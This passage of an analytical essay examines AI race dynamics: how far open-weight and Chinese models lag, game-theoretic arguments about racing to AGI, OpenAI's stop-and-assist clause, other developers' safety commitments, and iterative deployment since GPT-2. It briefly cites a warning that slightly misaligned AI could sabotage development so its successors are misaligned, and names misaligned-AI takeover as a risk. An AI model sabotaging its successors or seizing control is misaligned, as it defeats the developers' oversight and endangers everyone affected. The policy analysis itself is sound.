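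Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score. By this method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

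Kimi's score suggests that China is about three months behind, but Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the American lead at six to nine months. The longer figure may be closer to the truth, since Mowshowitz argues that companies trying to catch up concentrate on headline scores and so look closer than they are. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with private models. That applies to Chinese laboratories too, so it is unclear whether accounting for private models would make the gap longer or shorter.

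The gap in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates that America has about seven times as much as China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, and the Chinese site will probably remain far behind it until at least 2028. The gap in the supply of new chips is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. These ratios measure different things (a country's total, its largest site and one manufacturer's output), but they all suggest that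 China would be at a serious disadvantage if AI research came to depend on running millions of AI researchers.

Putting these leads into the formula shows how much depends on the speed of takeoff:

| Gap | Lead | Advantage if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Advantage if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | about 1 month or less | up to 1.2 times | up to 2 times |
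| Closed and open-weight models | 2 to 6 months | 1.5 to 3.2 times | 4 to 64 times |
| America and China | 3 to 9 months | 1.8 to 5.7 times | 8 to 512 times |

At the current pace, none of these leads looks decisive. If capability doubled every month, the American lead over China might be decisive, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would be far ahead of the other unless one began to accelerate first.

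### The argument for racing

In an ordinary market, the second-best company can still do well. The case for racing depends on the assumption that in AI, the first to pass some threshold wins everything. Second place would then be worth little, and even a slightly better chance of coming first could justify a large sacrifice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the argument for racing: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while others don't will have a decisive strategic advantage; it matters enormously who that is; and somebody else is racing or probably will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in 2024, warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Anthropic makes a milder version of this case in its scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's ruling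 party to catch up.

A fast takeoff supports the second assumption and makes it harder to catch up later. In a gradual takeoff, a company or country in second place can copy the leader, buy its products and try again with the next generation, so taking a large risk to win would be hard to justify.

### When racing stops being the best choice

*Against racing to AGI* treats the decision whether to race as a game between two states. Each can either hold back or race, where racing means prioritizing being the first to reach AGI over other concerns. The numbers below rank the outcomes for the state that is choosing. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

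| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with a higher risk of catastrophe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with doubts about a decisive advantage as well | 3 | 1 |

With the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, racing is the dominant choice, meaning it is better for each state whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

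Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of both states racing from 2 to 1. They argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by a rival that expects to lose. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first of these dangers. Racing is still the dominant choice at the lower value, because a state gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if the other state doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if it does.

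They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because theft, sabotage or loss of control could keep the winner from dominating. A state whose rival holds back now gains nothing by racing, and the paper concludes that racing is no longer dominant. This slightly overstates the change, because on these numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state would have to expect somewhat worse results from racing before it had a reason to prefer holding back.

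How much bleaker? The paper's rankings can't answer this, but a rough calculation can. Let dominance be worth 4, mutual restraint 3, ending up level after a race 2, and being dominated 0. Assume for now that losing control of AI is as bad as being dominated, so it is also worth 0. If the rival holds back, a state that races can expect the following:

| Estimate | Racer dominates | Humans lose control | Neither side dominates | Value of racing |
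|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 80% | 5% | 15% | 3.5 |
| Alignment is harder | 65% | 20% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Theft or sabotage prevents half the wins | 40% | 5% | 55% | 2.7 |

Holding back is worth 3, so racing is the better choice only under the optimistic estimate. With these values, racing is better only if the chance of dominating exceeds the chance of losing control by more than 50 percentage points. A faster takeoff could raise both chances. It makes a lead more valuable but gives the leader less time to notice that its systems are misaligned. Racing therefore appeals most to people who expect a fast takeoff and think alignment will be fairly easy.

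The case for racing is much stronger if the rival is already racing. If the two racers would be evenly matched, joining is better whenever the rival's chance of dominating alone exceeds the risk of losing control that a second racer adds. For example, if the rival has a 65 percent chance of dominating alone, and a second racer raises the risk of losing control from 20 to 40 percent, joining is clearly better, because the added risk is only 20 percentage points.

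This changes if losing control is much worse than being dominated, as it would be if it meant human extinction. If losing control is worth minus 8, joining the race is better only when the rival's chance of dominating is more than five times the extra risk. In the same example, five times the extra 20 points is 100, which is more than 65, so the state should hold back even though its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance but leave this out of their numbers. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

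They deny that any rival is certain to race. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told Congress in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Both assessments predate the American restrictions of November 2026, which could change China's goals. Chinese companies may also act on different aims from those of policymakers.

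A state or company may also race because it can't tell whether its rival is holding back. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson pointed out that Anthropic could roughly see how much computing power OpenAI would get, but might not know how quickly OpenAI's software was improving. A careful company that suspected a rival of being close to a software explosion might take more risks itself. The rival could reason the same way, and each would then bring about what the other feared. Governments might try to prevent this by threatening sabotage or setting up shared projects, but both carry their own dangers.

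### Spending the lead on safety

Advocates of racing have a good reply to much of this. Someone will be in front when AI becomes dangerous, and if it is a careful developer with a comfortable lead, it can slow down and work on safety. A careful developer in second place can't make the leader do the same. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* uses this argument to support extending America's lead over China, which would give America more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Safety researchers may also need the most capable models, both to study and to help with their research.

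To stay ahead, a leader needs a lead longer than its safety work will take. Suppose it finds a serious fault that it can fix only by training the model again, which takes three months. If finding the cause and testing the new model take two more months, and the leader wants to be a month ahead at the end, it needs a lead of six months. A second attempt would bring the total to eleven. Many faults would be quicker to fix without full retraining. But nobody knows how much work making a superintelligence safe would take, and it could be far more than two rounds of training.

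A lead of six to nine months over China would be long enough for one such attempt, but three months would be too short. The leading American developers can use that lead for safety only if they all slow down together. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI would probably pass it within weeks, and Anthropic would have given up its position without slowing the frontier.

If AI systems did safety research ten times as fast as people do now, they could fit 30 months' worth of work into three. Some work, such as long training runs, would not speed up that much, and the leader would be relying on systems whose alignment was still in doubt. Davidson warns that slightly misaligned AI could sabotage the development process so that its successors are misaligned too.

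Racing also reduces the time for safety research before any lead can add to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Suppose that racing cuts the path to AGI from two years to one and produces a six-month lead. The leader loses a year of research with the earlier models and gains six months with the most capable one. This is better for safety only if a month of research with the most capable model is worth more than two months with the earlier ones. It might be, because the later models could do much more work, but advocates of racing have to show that it is.

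Finally, the leader has to be willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's ability to make AI safe stays ahead of its AI's capability. Tests can show when capability is about to overtake that ability, but they do little good if the developer can't or won't stop. Racing makes stopping harder because it favours people and organisations that treat every delay as a danger.

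In 2023, Davidson proposed that AI developers decide in advance when to pause. A developer would pause if AI had doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth at the 2020 to 2023 rate took less than 18 months, or if its models could do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on their own. It could continue only if it already had certain protections, including security strong enough to prevent theft by states and safeguards against AI tampering with its successors. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, which suggests that the first condition has been met or soon will be, although the estimate uses a different measure and a later baseline.

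A developer that sets its own rule can change it when a rival gets close. Davidson therefore wanted an outside body, such as a government agency, to approve the most dangerous decisions at every leading developer. Each company would then know that its rivals faced the same check. Some employees of frontier AI companies now want something similar. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 of them signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

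## What developers' mission statements assume about who gets there first

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI planned for the possibility that another developer would build AGI first. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI meant to build AGI itself, but it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

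People now call this the stop-and-assist clause, and it makes most sense if only one developer can win. If several developers were going to reach AGI within months of each other and none would dominate, OpenAI would have little reason to give up its own project. The clause also implies that coming second is nearly as good as winning, provided that the winner is careful and has roughly the same goals as OpenAI. In the racing game, by contrast, a state that let its rival dominate got nothing, so no state would volunteer to come second.

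The winner would gain time for safety work. With its nearest rival out of the race, it would only have to stay ahead of the next competitor, and it would have the former rival's help.

### How the clause would work

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the other project has good values, so the decision would presumably fall to OpenAI, which has the most to lose by saying yes. Outside ratings could help a little. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies, giving Anthropic 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28 out of 4.3. If OpenAI accepted that ranking, it would have to regard Anthropic as more safety-conscious than itself. But the grades are based mostly on published policies and company disclosures, and OpenAI could reasonably object that these reveal little about what a company would do with AGI.

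Closeness is no easier to judge. Someone who relied on the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would conclude that nobody is close, while someone who shared Cotra's view of Anthropic's acceleration might conclude that Anthropic already qualifies. OpenAI would also have to make this estimate without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. If the takeoff lasts only months, OpenAI would have to act on a two-year trigger before the takeoff starts, based only on a forecast.

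"Assisting" could mean lending the other project OpenAI's safety researchers and security staff, or handing over its chips, engineers and model weights. The first fits the purpose of the clause better, since extra chips would speed up a project that OpenAI wanted to give more time. "Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training frontier models but keeps selling the ones it has, or that it leaves the business.

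The Charter doesn't address competition law, which might obstruct the plan. American law generally lets a company leave a market on its own, but it is much stricter about agreements between rivals to stop competing, and regulators might review a large transfer of staff and technology as a merger. OpenAI planned to settle the details through agreements with the other project, which is legally riskier than stopping on its own. A government could approve the arrangement in advance, but if OpenAI waited for the trigger before asking, a one-year review would use up half of the time.

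### Several leaders at once

The clause is hardest to apply in a close race, and the race looks close in late 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models are roughly tied, and Google DeepMind is a serious competitor. The Future of Life Institute reports that several of the companies it assesses expect AGI within two to five years, so the most optimistic forecasts already fall within the Charter's two-year window.

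Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a 60 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years. Both rivals would pass the typical trigger for OpenAI's promise to stop competing. But the promise applies only to a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and neither rival is ahead. OpenAI could therefore keep competing without breaking the promise, even though the clause was supposed to prevent this kind of race.

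OpenAI could also step aside voluntarily, for Anthropic, for example. Anthropic's usable lead would then be its lead over Google DeepMind, which might be no longer than its lead over OpenAI. One round of retraining and testing could take six months. Anthropic would have that long only if Google DeepMind stepped aside as well and the lead over China was at the upper end of the estimates. The result would be a single project with most of America's frontier talent behind it. In the same Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and it's hard to see how it could keep both promises unless someone outside the winning project controlled it.

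OpenAI has shown little sign of seeing Anthropic as a project to assist. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, according to Desmarais in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Taking a rival's customer is ordinary business, and the deal didn't breach the clause.

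### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI still publishes the Charter, and it partly recommitted to it in October 2025 while turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, but agreed not to in exchange for 20 concessions. One of Delaware's conditions was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025).

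Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the original plan, concludes that OpenAI thereby renewed the stop-and-assist promise. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition adds that the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it has not done.

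*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that the attorneys general can still go to court if they think OpenAI has broken its conditions. But to enforce this promise, they would have to persuade a judge that a specific rival had the right values and a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

The other possible enforcer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety and security matters the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. It's unclear whether leaving the race would count as a safety and security matter. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the clause, but leaving would also be a major commercial decision.

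The Foundation isn't very independent either. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the two who don't is Paul Christiano, who made the case for gradual takeoff in 2018 and joined the Foundation's board in September. The Foundation also owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It probably wouldn't receive those additional shares if it helped a rival win.

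### OpenAI's plans of 2026

OpenAI's more recent statements describe the future differently. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes that either a "small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, which he calls much better. On his personal blog that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and his solution was "for no one to have the ring". If nobody should have the ring, it makes little sense to help the best candidate get it.

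*Our principles* omits the old clause's promise to step aside. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This approach suits a world with many developers better than the old clause does, because OpenAI wouldn't have to choose which developer to step aside for. But *Our principles* sets no trigger for such a period, and OpenAI alone would decide when one had come.

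Altman didn't revoke the Charter or even mention it, so Desmarais goes a little too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. Still, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, so it is odd that he left out the Charter's best-known promise without explanation. By June, OpenAI (2026) was saying that the five new principles guide its work. The company therefore has two sets of principles, and only the older one, which it agreed with the attorneys general to use, includes stop-and-assist.

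The new principles assume gradual, distributed progress. Altman wants society to face, understand and adapt to each successive level of capability, and he acknowledges that this takes time. But six weeks later OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan that could leave society much less time to adapt. Its three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and think that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

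OpenAI wants power to be spread widely, and it argues that alignment is too hard to solve quickly without AI systems that do research. Both aims are reasonable, but they could conflict. Suppose that capability doubles every month and OpenAI uses each new model privately for three months before releasing it. Everyone on Earth could have a personal AGI, but OpenAI's would always be eight times as capable as theirs. The plan works only if progress stays slow enough that such a delay doesn't matter, or if other developers keep up with OpenAI's private models.

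To address runaway AI progress, Altman and Pachocki propose an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary. No such organisation exists, so the plan depends on governments creating one before the automated researcher makes it urgent.

Altman's focus on access also leaves open how many companies would provide it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he doesn't present a range of competing providers as the alternative to concentration, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising power. OpenAI addressed this in November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. They also want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence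 may exceed human ability. OpenAI would have less need to ask its rivals for such an agreement if it expected to win alone.

### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic set out its plan in *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023. It said it was building frontier models, despite thinking them potentially dangerous, because some of the worst safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability. It accepted that this work could also speed up the AI race.

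Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard alignment would be, so it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers are mostly risks such as misuse. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic's role is to find safe methods and spread them. In the pessimistic one, AI safety may be unsolvable. Anthropic would then try to show that current techniques are insufficient and, in words the Future of Life Institute quotes, "push for halting AI progress".

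These scenarios differ in how hard alignment is, not in how fast takeoff is or who leads it. But Anthropic's plan still depends on speed, because the company has to find out which scenario it is in while there is time to act. In a gradual takeoff, it could find a fault in one model, publish the evidence and spend a year persuading other developers. In a takeoff of a few months, the most convincing evidence might come from a model that rivals were about to match, leaving little time to persuade them. Anthropic most needs other developers to listen in the pessimistic scenario, because they would keep building frontier models if it halted only its own work.

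Anthropic now puts more weight on what its competitors do. It originally promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety measures, whatever other companies were doing, but it dropped that promise in the 2026 version of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on several developers and that strict measures by only one could be counterproductive. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic now commits to delaying development as needed only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

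This condition is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's clause, which promised that OpenAI would stop if it was clearly behind a good rival. Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. The two companies are about a month apart or less, so neither promise clearly applies. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but it also means that the commitment constrains Anthropic least in a close race, which is the kind it is in. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, in which democracies must stay ahead of China, give it another reason not to fall back.

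### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

Google DeepMind's fullest plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which its safety team published in April 2025. The team considered it plausible that AGI, which it put at roughly the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults, would arrive before 2030. According to the Future of Life Institute, the plan deliberately proceeds in steps, making today's frontier models safe and then checking the methods again at each new level of capability. This works if the levels arrive slowly enough for the checks to finish. The team left superintelligence and strong recursive self-improvement out of scope and called the result "a roadmap rather than a solution". If Koray Kavukcuoglu was right in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement already contributes to the laboratory's gains, the plan needs to cover it soon.

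Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the most explicit case for distributed progress. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that open models prevent power from concentrating, and that wide deployment lets larger actors "check the power of smaller bad actors". This assumes that the larger actors are well-intentioned and that their extra computing power matters more than any head start the attackers have. In a fast takeoff, a small group that was first to use a dangerous capability could do its damage before anyone stopped it. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg still wanted to give people as much power as possible, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

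xAI describes its mission as understanding the universe, which doesn't settle who should build AGI first or what the others should do. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 deals with particular dangers, and for an emergency it includes a commitment to "fully shut down the relevant system" until the company has a more targeted response. This could contain one faulty model in either kind of takeoff, as long as the model hasn't already spread or learned to resist. It isn't a plan for a race.

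The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has published very little. In May 2024 one of its executives, Liu Jiang, predicted that AGI would reach the level of an ordinary person within five to ten years, which leaves room for a gradual approach. He also announced a "superalignment" initiative to make sure a superhuman system follows human values. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index, Z.ai said it had no explicit strategy for existential risk but was developing one. By summer 2026 it said it had one internally.

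### Which companies publish a strategy

The Future of Life Institute looks for such plans with its Existential Safety Strategy indicator, which measures whether a company has published a concrete plan for keeping AGI or superintelligence under control, including clear criteria for halting development and a way to prevent extreme concentration of power. In summer 2026 none of the nine companies had one. The grades below cover the wider category of existential safety, which also includes monitoring and research.

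| Company | Published strategy for controlling AGI | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None explicit, but regular updates to its research and planning | D+ |
| OpenAI | None explicit, but regular updates to its research and planning | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | None explicit, but regular updates to its research and planning | D |
| Meta | None, but it has started to engage with the subject | F |
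| xAI | None, and no sign that its early efforts continued | F |
| Z.ai | None in public; the company says it has an internal one | F |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None | F |

None of them had published a numerical estimate of how likely its methods were to fail, either. The Institute's standard was high, and a company could have a good plan it keeps private. But a private plan can't reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down.

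The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five days before OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*. The document probably wouldn't have changed the result, because although Altman and Pachocki explain why they want an automated researcher and insist that people must be able to steer it, they don't specify a test it would have to pass or a result that would make OpenAI stop building it.

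### Adaptation or retreat

The more generous of two readings of these changes is that developers have adjusted to a world that turned out differently from the one they planned for. OpenAI wrote its Charter when it was a small nonprofit that could imagine one project nearing AGI while the others were far behind. By 2025 it was describing AGI as continuous progress rather than a single transformative moment. Its contract with Microsoft used to end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, but that clause appears to have ended in April 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If AGI has no clear threshold and several companies are approaching it at about the same time, a promise to help the front-runner is out of date.

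On the other reading, the companies made demanding promises when they had little to lose and dropped them when keeping them would have required a real sacrifice. OpenAI had little to give up when it made its promise in 2018, but by April 2026 investors valued it at around $800 billion. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, and one of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Because four competitors loosened their commitments in the same direction, commercial pressure is a simpler explanation than a change of view about takeoff speeds.

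OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports the removal, which critics took as a sign that profit now came first. But the new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, was already in the 2018 Charter, which put safety in the next sentence. OpenAI's earlier deletion of a wish to share its plans and capabilities openly is more telling. That wish was in the filings for 2016 and 2017 but was gone by 2020.

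The two readings imply different replacements. A company that was only adapting would replace a promise designed for one leader with a promise designed for several that was about as specific and demanding. OpenAI could, for example, commit to slowing down if two named rivals did the same and an outside body confirmed it. Its November statement goes some way towards this. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each new threshold. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't name the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Adaptation explains well enough why the 2018 promise no longer fits, but not why OpenAI,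 eight years later, hasn't published a replacement that anyone could hold it to.

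## Releasing models step by step, or holding back until the end

OpenAI has said little about what would make it stop, but it has explained at length why it keeps releasing models. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each. This is the natural plan for a developer that expects a gradual takeoff, and Altman still relied on it in *Our principles*. A developer could instead build superintelligence in private and sell nothing along the way. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded a company in 2024 to do that.

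### The argument for early release

One of the four premises in the argument for iterative deployment is that failures show up while systems are still weak. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its developer can correct or withdraw it, but the same fault could be disastrous in a system that runs hospitals. Testers catch some faults before release, but millions of users will try things that no tester thought of.

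Releasing models step by step also assumes that society adapts. Schools, courts and legislatures respond more readily to a product that people use than to a forecast. But they need time, and months may not be enough.

Each step must also be small. A slightly more capable model will probably fail in slightly worse ways, but a much more capable one could fail in ways that nobody has seen. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, said in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that the approach works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would stay that similar.

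Finally, the lessons from one model have to carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes an "iterative, empirical approach" in which researchers try to align capable systems and learn from what works. The company hoped to build a system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. That plan fails if the methods that worked on this system don't work on its successors.

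A fast takeoff mainly threatens society's ability to adapt, because laws and habits don't change faster when AI does. A sudden jump in capability would make it harder for developers to release models in small steps and apply lessons from one model to the next, even if years of slow progress followed.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a version with 117 million parameters instead.

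In May the company introduced "staged release", which meant releasing a family of models gradually, with time to study the effects after each stage. It published a 345-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Each was two to three times as large as the one before. Selected research partners got the larger versions early.

Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI some evidence to act on. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full one. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Other partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's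 output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

This supports the premise about early failures, because the partners found a real danger in a model too weak to do much damage. It provides less evidence about the other premises, since GPT-2 would probably have done little harm even if OpenAI had published it all at once.

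The episode also showed that staged release can delay a capability only until someone else builds it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. By November, other developers had released larger language models. A leak can also end the delay. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI began to release in stages in 2022. The model's weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access. Serious research on a model's social effects, by contrast, usually takes several weeks, months or even years.

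### From "one shot" to a continuous process

By 2023, OpenAI had turned the experiment into a general strategy. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed continuing to deploy weaker systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The company wanted people to learn about AI, and governments to regulate it, while the stakes were still fairly low.

OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing models outweighed the benefits, but it didn't say what evidence would persuade it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI also called for independent audits before new releases, but the company would still decide for itself when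 the dangers outweighed the benefits.

ChatGPT had already shown that a small technical step can have a large social effect. In an interview recorded in early 2023, Altman said OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost three years earlier to avoid dropping "a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". He thought people should have been able to predict ChatGPT from GPT-3, and wanted to understand why he had misjudged the reaction (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*). Developers usually measure a step by capability, but society has to adapt to its effects, which also depend on price, convenience and publicity.

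In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the company's policy as the result of a change of mind. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but now saw the first AGI as one in a series of gradually more useful systems. It reasoned that if progress is discontinuous, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, it argued, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, so deployment helps safety rather than hindering it.

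Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He praised most of the document but said that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage. He said that none of the company's caution came from thinking that AGI would be discontinuous.

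The 2019 announcement, which Brundage co-wrote, supports his account of OpenAI's motive. It discusses fake news, spam and impersonation, all of which a weak model could produce, and never mentions a sudden arrival of AGI. But he slightly overstates how much of the staged release was planned. In February, OpenAI said only that it was not releasing the trained model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the staged release in May as a revision of that stance. OpenAI seems to have arrived at iterative deployment partly by trying it, but that is little reason to dismiss its initial caution.

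The argument matters because it could affect how much evidence OpenAI requires before it stops a release. Brundage feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to stop one. Such evidence might still arrive in time in a gradual takeoff, but a developer that waited for it in a takeoff of a few months would probably act too late. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that concern about GPT-2 looks silly in hindsight, but nobody knew that beforehand, and OpenAI found out while it could still have withdrawn the model. He thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

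### Why OpenAI preferred short timelines

*Planning for AGI and beyond* also compared four possible futures, combining short or long timelines (the time left until AGI) with a slow or fast takeoff afterward. OpenAI wrote that many of its staff considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Little time before AGI, but time to experiment and adapt afterwards | Little time before or after |
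| Long timelines | Time before and after | Time to prepare, but little experience with the most dangerous systems |

The bottom-left future, with long timelines and a slow takeoff, looks better than the one OpenAI preferred, because it gives people time both before AGI and during the takeoff. OpenAI's argument works only if waiting longer for AGI tends to make the takeoff faster, which would make that future hard to get. The company suggested this was so because developers might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

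The point about coordination was reasonable in 2023, when only a few companies, all Western, were close to the frontier. Agreement is probably harder now that Chinese developers are three to nine months behind. But OpenAI's own releases helped to attract the competition, so a developer that hurries because it expects rivals may make them come sooner. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a starting gun and says it massively increased spending on AI.

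Hurrying also leaves less time to prepare before takeoff. Suppose that it brings AGI three years closer but stretches the takeoff from six months to eighteen. People lose three years of preparation and gain one year of experience with very capable systems, so hurrying helps only if a month during takeoff is worth more than three months before it. This is possible, because governments often act only on dangers they can see, and safety researchers learn most from the systems they are worried about. However, a developer can shorten timelines by working faster but has much less control over the speed of takeoff, so it would give up the three years without knowing whether it would gain the extra one.

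### The compute overhang and OpenAI's chips

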